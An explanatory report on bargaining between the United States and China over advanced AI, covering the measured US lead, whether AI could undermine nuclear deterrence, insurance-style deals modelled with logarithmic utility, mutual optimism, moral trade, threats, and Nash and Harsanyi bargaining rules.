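# Bargaining between rival powers over the future of AI, and what makes an offer of cooperation credible

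## The rivals, the stakes and the basic ideas of bargaining

In bargaining over the future of AI, rival states try to agree on how fast to build very powerful AI, who controls it and who gains from it, rather than settling these questions by racing. The United States and China matter most. They compete for the lead in the technology and want different things from it, and no higher authority can make either of them keep a promise. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied such bargains for decades, mostly over wages, borders and weapons. Bargaining over AI is hard because some of its builders expect it to surpass human ability altogether, and the first state to build such AI might no longer need to bargain with anyone.

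### The parties

Private companies build the leading models in both countries. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the Chinese developers as technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese firms publish their best models for anyone to download. That matters for a deal because neither the firm nor Beijing can take back a model that thousands of people have copied.

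American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since 2024, but Washington mostly describes the contest as a race. The White House plan for AI is titled "Winning the Race". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite that recommendation among others in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who assume that China is already racing are misjudging what it would do without a deal.

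Although companies build AI, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, gives three reasons to treat governments as the bargainers. First, governments can buy what companies make. The Pentagon, for example, has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, the US government may become more closely tied to the companies as AI grows more powerful. Third, rivals may believe these ties are close even if they stay loose. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

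Whatever the two powers agree or fail to agree on will affect other countries, some of which have leverage of their own. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese firms that cannot buy the best American chips, a loophole that Washington has been closing. Both powers want the market in developing countries, and India could partner with the United States to reach it.

### AI at the end of 2026

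On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the score in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They also reported an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a weaker, downloadable Chinese model, built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The best models still fall short in some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee.

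Most measurements put the American lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a different index, and cites an estimate that the gap may grow to nine months. These figures are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds roughly two months to the lead for models that American companies have built but not yet released.

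Some accounts make the race look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. In September Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quoted a China specialist who called the American lead "narrow and fragile". The accounts differ partly because they use different units, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close, but they also disagree about the size of the lead itself. American labs have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that Chinese labs make up half of that lead by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The lead therefore depends partly on how well American companies guard their models, and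 that could change quickly in either direction.

Measuring the US lead more accurately might not settle how far ahead Washington feels. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

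### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match capable humans at most of them. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined estimate gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that the dates in such estimates have since moved much closer, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. They add that superintelligence might follow soon after, because AI that is good at AI research could help build a successor that is even better at it.

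A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The United States alone had the atomic bomb in 1945, but it did not keep that position, because its monopoly lasted only four years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two related kinds of superiority. A state might gain cyberweapons or drones that let it coerce rivals while their nuclear weapons still protected them from conquest. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that protection too.

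Informed people disagree on whether AI could ever give a state the second kind, and the answer depends on nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that as long as that threat stands, it limits what even a far more advanced state can force on others.

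The main argument that AI could remove the threat is about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to do all at once, such as finding every submarine and mobile launcher, destroying every silo and shooting down any missiles that survived. All of this is physically possible but has cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender against missiles runs out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work behind military hardware and cut its cost about tenfold. An interceptor at $100,000 would reverse the ratio for the country with the AI lead, which could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and satellites that search the oceans for submarines.

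The estimate of a tenfold cost reduction is the weak point. Pimpale draws on the financial accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving must come from cheaper parts and production, which Pimpale thinks is possible but supports mainly with examples.

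James Fearon, a political scientist, makes the main case on the other side in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so thousands of things must go right the first time, against an opponent who is free to add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose its moves at random. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a country needs to deter an invasion. It has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still make it very hard to invade.

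Fearon's point about certainty still holds if hardware gets cheaper, because an attacker needs to know that the strike will work, and no amount of spending makes a full test possible. Pimpale's scenario also requires a lead that lasts through years of construction, and the measured lead is about seven months. That lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research for whoever is ahead, so the scenario remains possible, but present evidence favours the sceptics. A bargain, however, depends on what leaders believe. A government that fears losing its deterrent has reason to act on that fear, and in the worst case to attack first, whether or not engineers share it.

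### Why the two sides want different futures

Suppose that in 2040 most children learn history from an AI tutor. Chinese regulations already require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and a tutor that followed this rule would teach the Communist Party's account of the past, with social stability as the measure of success. In a future Washington would prefer, families would choose among different tutors from rival companies, and a tutor could tell its pupils that the government had been wrong. Officials who want the first arrangement would consider the second disorderly, while its supporters would call the first indoctrination.

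The contrast relies on *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), whose author is a critic of Beijing. Drexel is about as critical of Washington, and argues that it has no worked-out vision of what democratic AI should be for, so the American side of the contrast is more a tendency than a programme.

This condition is called *value pluralism*. The parties hold different and lasting views of what a good future is, so a bargain must satisfy each by its own standards. More information would not remove the difference, because the two sides can agree on every fact about the tutor and still rank the outcomes in opposite order. Their aims do overlap in places. Neither government gains if AI escapes human control, and Fearon suggests both could want to keep AI-designed weapons away from terrorists.

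### Two heirs and a house

The basic terms of bargaining are easier to learn from a smaller dispute. Ruth and Daniel inherit a house worth $600,000 under a badly written will. If they cannot agree, they will go to court, where a judge will give the whole house to one of them. Each has an even chance of winning, and each will pay $60,000 in legal fees whoever wins.

The lawsuit is their *no-deal outcome*, what each side expects if talks fail. On average it is worth $240,000 to each of them, half of $600,000 minus the fees. Each should therefore refuse any settlement that gives them less than that. Any division that gives Ruth between $240,000 and $360,000, and Daniel the rest, leaves both better off than the lawsuit. These divisions make up the *bargaining range*, the set of terms that every party prefers to the no-deal outcome.

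Each party's attitude to risk also matters, because the lawsuit is a gamble. Ruth may dread losing so much that she would take a guaranteed $200,000 instead. That sum is her *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that a party values exactly as much as a given gamble. The *surplus* is what is left to divide after each party has received its certainty equivalent of the no-deal outcome. Each later row of the table changes one assumption from the first row, and only the second row uses a certainty equivalent that differs from the average.

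| Situation | Ruth's minimum | Daniel's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds in court | $240,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Ruth dreads losing | $200,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| A 10 percent risk that the house, uninsured, burns down before the ruling | $210,000 | $210,000 | $180,000 |
| Each heir expects to win with 75 percent probability | $390,000 | $390,000 | None: the minimums exceed the value of the house by $180,000 |

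The last two rows apply to AI. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: that the rival wins it, that it leads to war, and that humanity loses control of what the winner builds. Like the fire, war and loss of control threaten what the parties are fighting over, so they widen the range of deals worth making, provided that both sides take them seriously and a deal would actually reduce them. Overconfidence narrows that range. The heirs' surplus vanishes once each puts their own chance of winning above 60 percent, although they cannot both be right. Governments can easily make the same mistake about AI, because its strength is much harder to measure than the number of missiles or planes.

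A surplus alone does not produce a deal. Suppose the heirs agree that Ruth will take the house now and pay Daniel $300,000 in ten yearly instalments. Both prefer this to court. But once Ruth holds the deeds, she could sell the house, move abroad and stop paying, and if Daniel expects that, he will sue today. He needs a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe will be kept when the time comes. Patell and Guest explain that in game theory this belief has to rest on Ruth's incentives at that later date, so Daniel will trust her promise only if keeping it will still be in her interest. Heirs can arrange this easily, because Ruth can give Daniel a legal claim on the house that a court will enforce.

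Washington and Beijing have no such court to enforce a deal. Whichever pulls ahead in AI will be in Ruth's position, already holding the advantage but with most of its promises still to keep. Are there terms that both governments would prefer to continuing the race? Would those terms hold after one side had pulled ahead? And would either government believe a sincere offer from the other?

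## When sharing the future beats racing for all of it

Two rival governments can both prefer a deal to a race only if each would accept a guaranteed share of the future in place of a chance at all of it. Such a deal is a form of insurance. Rivals who don't know which of them will win can agree to share the prize, much as homeowners who don't know whose house will burn can agree to share the loss. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued that most parties would gain from such a scheme while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The research organisation Forethought modelled the choice numerically in an essay, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026).

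### A race for 10,000 units

In the model, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today. If they race, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both governments agree on *p*, the probability that the United States wins. If they make a deal instead, they divide the 10,000 units between them for certain.

The model also needs a measure of how much a government values what it holds, which economists call utility. Forethought sets utility to the base-10 logarithm of the units held, which is 0 for 1 unit, 1 for 10 units and 4 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount, so going from 10 units to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A government with these preferences cares much more about not losing everything than about getting all of the prize instead of half.

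For the United States, the race yields a utility of 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, or 4*p* on average. For China the average is 4(1 − *p*). Each side's certainty equivalent is the number of units whose logarithm equals that average, which is 10^(4*p*) for the United States and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) for China. Subtracting both from the total gives the surplus:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

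At even odds, each government's average is 2, so each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of racing. An even split would give each government 5,000.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal exists at any odds short of certainty, but the terms become more lopsided as the odds do. At even odds, either side would accept as little as 1 percent of the total. At a 99 percent chance of winning, the United States would insist on about 91 percent. Both sides prefer an even split to the race only while the United States' chance of winning, *p*, is between about 8 and 92 percent. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so the United States prefers 5,000 units to the race only while 4*p* is below 3.7, which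 gives the upper limit. The same calculation for China gives the lower limit.

Nobody knows which row of the table describes the present. Knowing that the United States leads by about seven months is not enough to calculate its probability of winning, and if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a decisive victory may be impossible.

### The cost of waiting

Forethought argues that putting off such a deal until both sides know more makes the expected surplus smaller, whatever the odds are today. If both governments expected the American chance to rise next year, they would already put it higher now, so the average of next year's possible estimates must equal today's. But a shift away from even odds lowers the surplus by more than an equal shift toward them raises it. If the odds are even today and one side or the other will have a 90 percent chance next year, the surplus will fall from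 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side is ahead.

The same thing happens when one side already leads. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning today, and next year that chance will be either 95 or 65 percent with equal probability, the surplus is about 8,400 today and will average about 6,600 next year. (These odds and the sums based on them are this report's, not Forethought's.)

The side that is ahead may still hold out. If the two governments always split the surplus equally, the United States would get about 5,790 units from a deal today and either 8,150 or 5,190 from a deal next year. Even a risk-averse American government values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 6,500, so it would rather wait. China would get 4,210 units today and values waiting at only about 2,980, so it wants to sign now.

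Forethought answers that China can offer the United States a large enough share to make signing early worthwhile. In this example, any deal today that gives the United States between about 6,500 and 7,020 units leaves both better off than waiting. The argument is sound within the model, but it requires the weaker side to open by offering to accept much less than half while it may still hope to catch up.

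### How much depends on the assumptions

The large surplus comes mostly from the logarithm. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Apart from the first row, the calculations are again the author's own.

| Assumption | Surplus at even odds | Surplus if the US has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's model | 9,800 | 3,688 |
| Utility is the square root of resources | about 4,900 | about 930 |
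| Utility is linear, so every unit counts the same | None | None |
| The loser keeps 100 units instead of 1 | about 8,000 | about 1,900 |
| A 20% chance that the race leaves both with 1 unit, which a deal removes | about 9,900 | about 8,900 |

A government with linear utility values a 50% chance of everything as much as a guaranteed half, so it gains nothing from a deal. Square-root utility is less risk-averse than logarithmic utility and leaves about half of Forethought's surplus when the odds are even.

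The main dispute is over which of these comes closest to real governments. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to think ordinary people are strongly risk-averse, since most would rather have certain power over their own life than a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives. Governments may be different. A leader who mainly wants to stay in office and keep the country safe could do both with a small fraction of 10,000 units. One who wants the whole world to live under a single system would consider half the future only half as good as all of it. Both kinds have led large states, and we have no measurement of which kind will be in charge when the choice arises.

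The fourth row is relevant to the argument about nuclear weapons. If a losing power would keep its nuclear deterrent, it would also keep much of what it has, so insurance against losing would be worth less to it. People who doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage should therefore expect a smaller surplus from this kind of deal, but also less harm from the race.

The last row matters most when one side is far ahead. Forethought's model assumes the race always has a winner, but war or a loss of control over AI could ruin both sides. If the chance of that is 20 percent, even an American government that would otherwise win 95 percent of the time should accept about 1,100 units rather than demand 6,310. This assumes the deal would remove the danger completely. A treaty that divided future wealth but let both sides build at full speed would remove very little of it.

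### When both sides expect to win

Forethought also assumes that the two governments agree on the odds. If each privately puts its own chance of winning at 95 percent, each demands 6,310 units. Their demands total about 12,600 units, but there are only 10,000 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

The more the parties fear losing, the more optimism a bargain can survive. With logarithmic utility, an even split stays acceptable until each side puts its own chance of winning above about 92 percent. With square-root utility the limit is about 70 percent, and with linear utility any shared optimism prevents a deal. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) gives the general rule for linear utility. It measures optimism by how far the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent. The bargaining range disappears once that excess is larger than the cost of fighting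 as a share of the prize. Ruth and Daniel's limit of 60 percent each follows from this rule, since their legal fees came to 20 percent of the value of the house.

There is good evidence that officials overrate their own judgement. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only about 57 percent of the time. In one question, half of the participants estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 percent. If an American official estimates the chance that America wins and a Chinese official estimates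 the chance that China wins, their answers may well also add up to more than 100 percent, without either having any secret reason for confidence.

Overconfidence of 10 points would hardly matter in Forethought's model, where it lowers the surplus at even odds from 9,800 to about 9,700. But it could prevent a deal if governments value resources almost linearly. The study measured quick survey answers and included no Chinese officials, so it cannot show how large the error would be in a considered decision about AI. Careful analysis may even lead to underconfidence, which an earlier study found in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. Overconfidence also seems fairly easy to reduce, since officials who first spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence gave more cautious and accurate answers.

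Political scientists disagree about whether optimism on both sides can cause a war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that it cannot. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that Fey and Ramsay's models let either side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Their objection seems even stronger for an AI race, because either government can race without the other's consent.

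In Slantchev and Tarar's model, one state makes a single offer to a rival without knowing whether the rival is strong or weak. A generous offer keeps the peace but gives a weak rival more than necessary. Suppose a strong rival would win a war 70 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. A strong rival then accepts no less than 60 percent of the prize, while a weak one accepts 20 percent. Offering 20 percent leads to war if the rival is strong, but the state still does better with that offer as long as it puts the chance of a strong rival below two-thirds. It can therefore rationally accept a risk of war of more than 60 percent. Uncertainty about how good a rival's unreleased AI is could lead to the same gamble.

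Optimism can also delay agreement. Parties who expect to learn more about their relative strength may both wait, because each believes the evidence will persuade the other. In one model that Yildiz reviews, they lose about 17 percent of the prize by waiting. When there is a deadline, they may wait until the last moment and lose about half. New AI models come out every few months, so Washington and Beijing always have fresh evidence to wait for. They also have no fixed deadline to make them settle, since nobody can say in advance when one of them will be decisively ahead.

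If each government expects the next year to favor it, both will see an advantage in waiting. This weakens Forethought's conclusion that both sides should want to sign early. The conclusion holds if they share an honest estimate of the odds.

### Abundance, rank and security

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of technology, gives a reason to think that fights over shares will matter less. His talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018), which became an article in 2024, compares ordinary growth with the growth that advanced AI might bring. Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50 percent and one power takes 90 percent of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the power left with 10 percent still has 200 times what it had before. Drexler calls the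 set of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists use Pareto's name for changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off.

Abundance also makes trying to seize most of the resources a poor bet. If utility is measured as the base-10 logarithm of resources, going from half of today's resources to half of the thousandfold total adds 3 points, and seizing 90 percent of that total adds only another 0.26. If a failed attempt would leave a side with what it has today, the attempt is worth making only when the risk of failure is below about 8 percent. Drexler adds that people probably lose interest in extra wealth even faster than the logarithm implies. Most would care far more about doubling an annual income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million.

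All of this concerns absolute gains, or what a state gets for itself, but states also care about relative gains, or what they get compared with a rival. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers describe the AI contest as zero-sum and believe that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins. If both governments cared only about the ratio between their holdings, no division could be better for both than the race, however large the total, because whatever raised one side's ratio would lower the other's.

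A partial concern for rank has a less obvious effect. Suppose each government dislikes a tenfold gain by its rival half as much as it likes a tenfold gain of its own. The author's own calculation with Forethought's figures gives these ranges for China's share of the 10,000 units:

| | Even odds | US has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only a state's own holdings count | 100 to 9,900 | 1.6 to 3,690 |
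| The rival's holdings count half as much, against it | about 950 to 9,050 | about 2 to 4 |

A moderate concern for rank leaves plenty of room for a deal between equals, but once one side is far ahead, it removes nearly everything the leader would otherwise have been willing to give. This is a stronger reason to bargain early than the shrinking surplus in the original model, and it may explain why a confident leader would see no reason to negotiate.

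Drexler accepts part of the objection. In the talk, he suggests that abundance could end poverty without changing anyone's rank. Billionaires might build starships, for example, while the poorest people own orbital spacecraft. That could reassure rich people who are afraid of losing their place. It does not help two governments that both want first place, because keeping today's order would leave whichever is ahead in first place. In the later article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem even when everyone is rich.

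Security is an even harder problem, because a rival with nine times as many resources could use them to build weapons. A government might therefore refuse a deal that made it 200 times richer. Drexler answers that AI could help build defensive systems that protect their owner without threatening anyone else, and that unequal wealth would then be safe. His article asserts that such stability is possible but leaves the details for elsewhere. Defence and attack are also hard to separate between nuclear powers. In Pimpale's scenario, a large force of missile interceptors, which are defensive weapons, destroys the weaker side's deterrent. Abundance may therefore remove much of the reason to fight over wealth but leave governments as afraid of each other as before.

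### Deciding too early

An early deal also means that people decide the distant future before they understand it. Forethought distinguishes regret about how a decision turned out from regret about the reasoning behind it. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost money but made no mistake. The worry is that a government may later realise it reasoned poorly even given what it knew at the time. Societies don't let children take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts for a similar reason, and every present government is almost as unprepared to judge some questions, such as the value of resources in space.

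During Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Those citizens had at least some chance to earn money again, whereas a state that signed away its claim to most future resources might never recover it.

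Forethought suggests several safeguards, including a cap on how much anyone can commit, such as 10 percent of an individual's eventual claim. A cap of that size would take away surprisingly little of the benefit of a deal between the two powers. Suppose they agree only that the winner of the race will give the loser 10 percent of the 10,000 units. At even odds, the author calculates that a race with this promise is worth as much to each side as 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for a race without it. The promise still benefits both sides when the American chance of winning is 95 percent, while an even split would not. Most of the benefit of insurance comes from not losing everything, so a deal can leave the larger part of the future undecided. However, the loser depends entirely on the winner to keep its promise after the race.

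A voiding clause would let the parties cancel a deal that was badly conceived. They could name a future AI model to judge this, assuming it will be wiser than they are now. The judge would have to tell a real mistake from simple disappointment, and a government about to win the race would have a strong incentive to present its disappointment as a mistake.

Governments have more experience with deals that expire or come up for review. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. *How to make the future better* recommends that any major new institution for governing superintelligence should lapse unless its members renew it. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that began under interim agreements and built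 the first global communications satellite network. For AI, Forethought imagines a first deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commits the parties to negotiate the rest near the end of that period.

An expiry date brings back the problem that an early deal was meant to solve. If one side is much stronger when the talks reopen, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the weaker side will lose the insurance it thought it had. Because both sides can foresee this, they may race to be stronger by that date, which could break up the first deal before it ends. A cap limits the damage from a foolish decision without setting a date to race towards, so it seems the better safeguard, at least while the balance between the powers is changing quickly.

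One reply to the essay's forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, would avoid the choice between sharing and racing. It proposes that two powers able to cooperate on superintelligence should agree not to build it until there is broad agreement on how to do so safely. That would give them time to think before dividing anything. If both sides complied, it would also keep the odds from shifting, which is the only drawback of delay in Forethought's model. If one side kept building in secret, the odds would shift faster than in an open race, because the other side would have stopped.

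## How powers with different values could divide or jointly direct AI

Even if the US and Chinese governments paused first, they would still have to settle whose values AI should serve. They want different things from AI, which allows deals that are better for both than a simple split. Forethought's model of the race leaves out this difference because it treats the prize as a set of identical units.

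### Trading across values

In a *moral trade*, each side concedes something it cares about less in exchange for something it cares about more. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first AGI. The winner will impose its view of nature on the world. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each movement has an even chance of winning, so if victory is worth 100 to it and defeat 0, each expects 50 from the race.

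But the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with insects that no larger animal depends on, and keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that each side would value this deal at about 60, more than the 50 a gamble is worth.

Governments with different priorities can gain from dividing control of AI even if they are risk-neutral. Suppose 80 percent of what Washington wants depends on how people use AI in the United States and 20 percent on how they use it in China, while Beijing's priorities are the reverse. If they race at even odds to direct AI in both countries, each can expect to get half of what it wants on average. If each directs AI only at home, each gets 80 percent for certain.

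The gamble is still better under some preferences. Someone who thinks a happy brain twice the size is worth four times as much would value half the universe at a quarter of the whole, and so would prefer a 50 percent chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare. But a leader who wants the whole world under one political system may have similar ones, and some people refuse to trade certain values for anything.

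### Choosing one deal from many

Many deals would be better for both movements than the race, so they need a way to choose one. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that economists still use. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the no-deal outcome:

(welfarists' score − their no-deal score) × (ecologists' score − their no-deal score)

The answer depends on which combinations of scores are possible. Tomasik uses a curve on which the ecologists' score is 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is the welfarists' score. Each additional point conceded to the welfarists lowers the ecologists' score by more than the one before. Raising *W* from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by 1 point, and raising it from 90 to 100 lowers their score by 19.

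If the two movements are equally likely to win, both no-deal scores are 50, and the product is largest when the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the no-deal scores are 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and the deal gives them about 33 and 89. (Tomasik reads 34 and 88 off a table that moves in steps of two.) Both movements still gain from the deal, but the welfarists' lower chance of winning the race cuts their score by almost half.

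Tomasik accepts that power decides the terms of such bargains, whatever people think is fair. Awkwardly, this means a government that expects to bargain under Nash's rule can get better terms by first improving what it would get without a deal, most obviously by building AI faster.

The two sides also don't have to follow Nash's rule. If one movement insists on a different deal that still leaves both above their no-deal scores, the other must accept it or lose what it would have gained. The deal that Nash's rule picks is a natural one to agree on if both sides think the rule is reasonable.

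### How far trade could carry a divided world

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether moral trade could lead to a future that achieves most of its potential value, as judged by whichever moral view is correct. They doubt that most people will come to share and act on that view, even with superintelligent advisers. They have more hope that a minority will hold it and trade with everyone else.

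In one example, most people want a pleasant and prosperous human society, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get almost everything they want. Trade also works well when the same resources can serve two views at once. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society whose members have plenty of both.

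Trade achieves much less when both sides want ever more of the same resources for different purposes. Two believers who care equally about worship but serve different gods have little to offer each other, and either could make a better bargain with an environmentalist. Likewise, if Washington and Beijing both care most about leading the world, they have less to trade than if one wanted leadership and the other mainly wanted security at home.

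Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that partial agreement combined with trade is a more realistic route to a very good future than general moral agreement, but they don't think it makes such a future likely. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and they compare the future to a much higher standard than a treaty needs to meet. Two governments could each do better from a deal than from a race and still waste most of what the future could offer.

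Concentrated power has been identified as one of the main obstacles to a good result. If only a few people can bargain, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct view. Broad participation doesn't guarantee a good result either, because a majority could ban something that matters little to its members but a great deal to a minority.

### Threats

Bargaining between value systems also creates opportunities for extortion. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. An ordinary trade would benefit both of them, but here Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved, whether or not he gives in.

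Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could ruin a future that trade would otherwise make very good. On many moral views, bad outcomes count for more than good ones, so carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small share of resources. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with scruples may make fewer threats and lose most of their resources to people without scruples.

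Nash's rule does not protect against this. In the example of the two movements at even odds, if the ecologists can credibly threaten to cut the welfarists' no-deal score from 50 to 20 without lowering their own, the bargain changes in their favor. On Tomasik's curve, the ecologists' score from the deal rises from 63 to 77, while the welfarists' falls from 61 to 48, which is less than the 50 they would have expected from a race without threats.

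Negotiators could agree to calculate the no-deal outcome as if neither side had made threats, but the side with the more frightening threat would lose by agreeing to this. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last. They also say they have not looked deeply into the problem, and that researchers publish little about it because describing threats may encourage people to make them. The danger from threats is therefore very uncertain, but it is a good reason to be wary of arguments that bargaining always improves on conflict.

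### Separate domains or one shared system

Governments that agree on what to trade must still decide how to carry out the deal. They could create separate domains, each run according to one side's values, or build one system that serves both sides. Tomasik describes both options for settling space. Each faction could receive a region to expand into, or the factions could agree on a single compromise "payload" and send it everywhere.

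Separate domains are simpler because neither side has to approve of what the other does. For example, the two governments would never have to agree on what an AI history tutor should say.

The arrangement works less well when one side cares about what happens in the other's domain. An American government might object to China using AI to monitor dissidents, even within China's own domain. AI-designed weapons and AI that escapes human control can also have effects across borders. Tomasik compares such spillovers to pollution, which one side can sometimes pay the other to reduce. A deal that covered only the two powers' own territory would also not settle their competition for markets in developing countries.

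A power might also try to take more than its share. Tomasik points out that under a uniform payload, a faction gains nothing by settling extra territory, because every region receives the same compromise. A single jointly owned AI could have a similar advantage if neither government had its own powerful AI with which to seize the other's domain. But the owners would have to decide in advance what the shared system should do when their wishes conflict.

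### What a jointly owned AI should maximise

The economist John Harsanyi provided the standard answer. Give each owner's utility a fixed weight and have the system maximise the weighted sum:

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two owners' utilities, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the system counts a unit of the first owner's utility one and a half times as much as a unit of the second's. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. When the owners have the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a sum of this form, so they only have to bargain over the weights.

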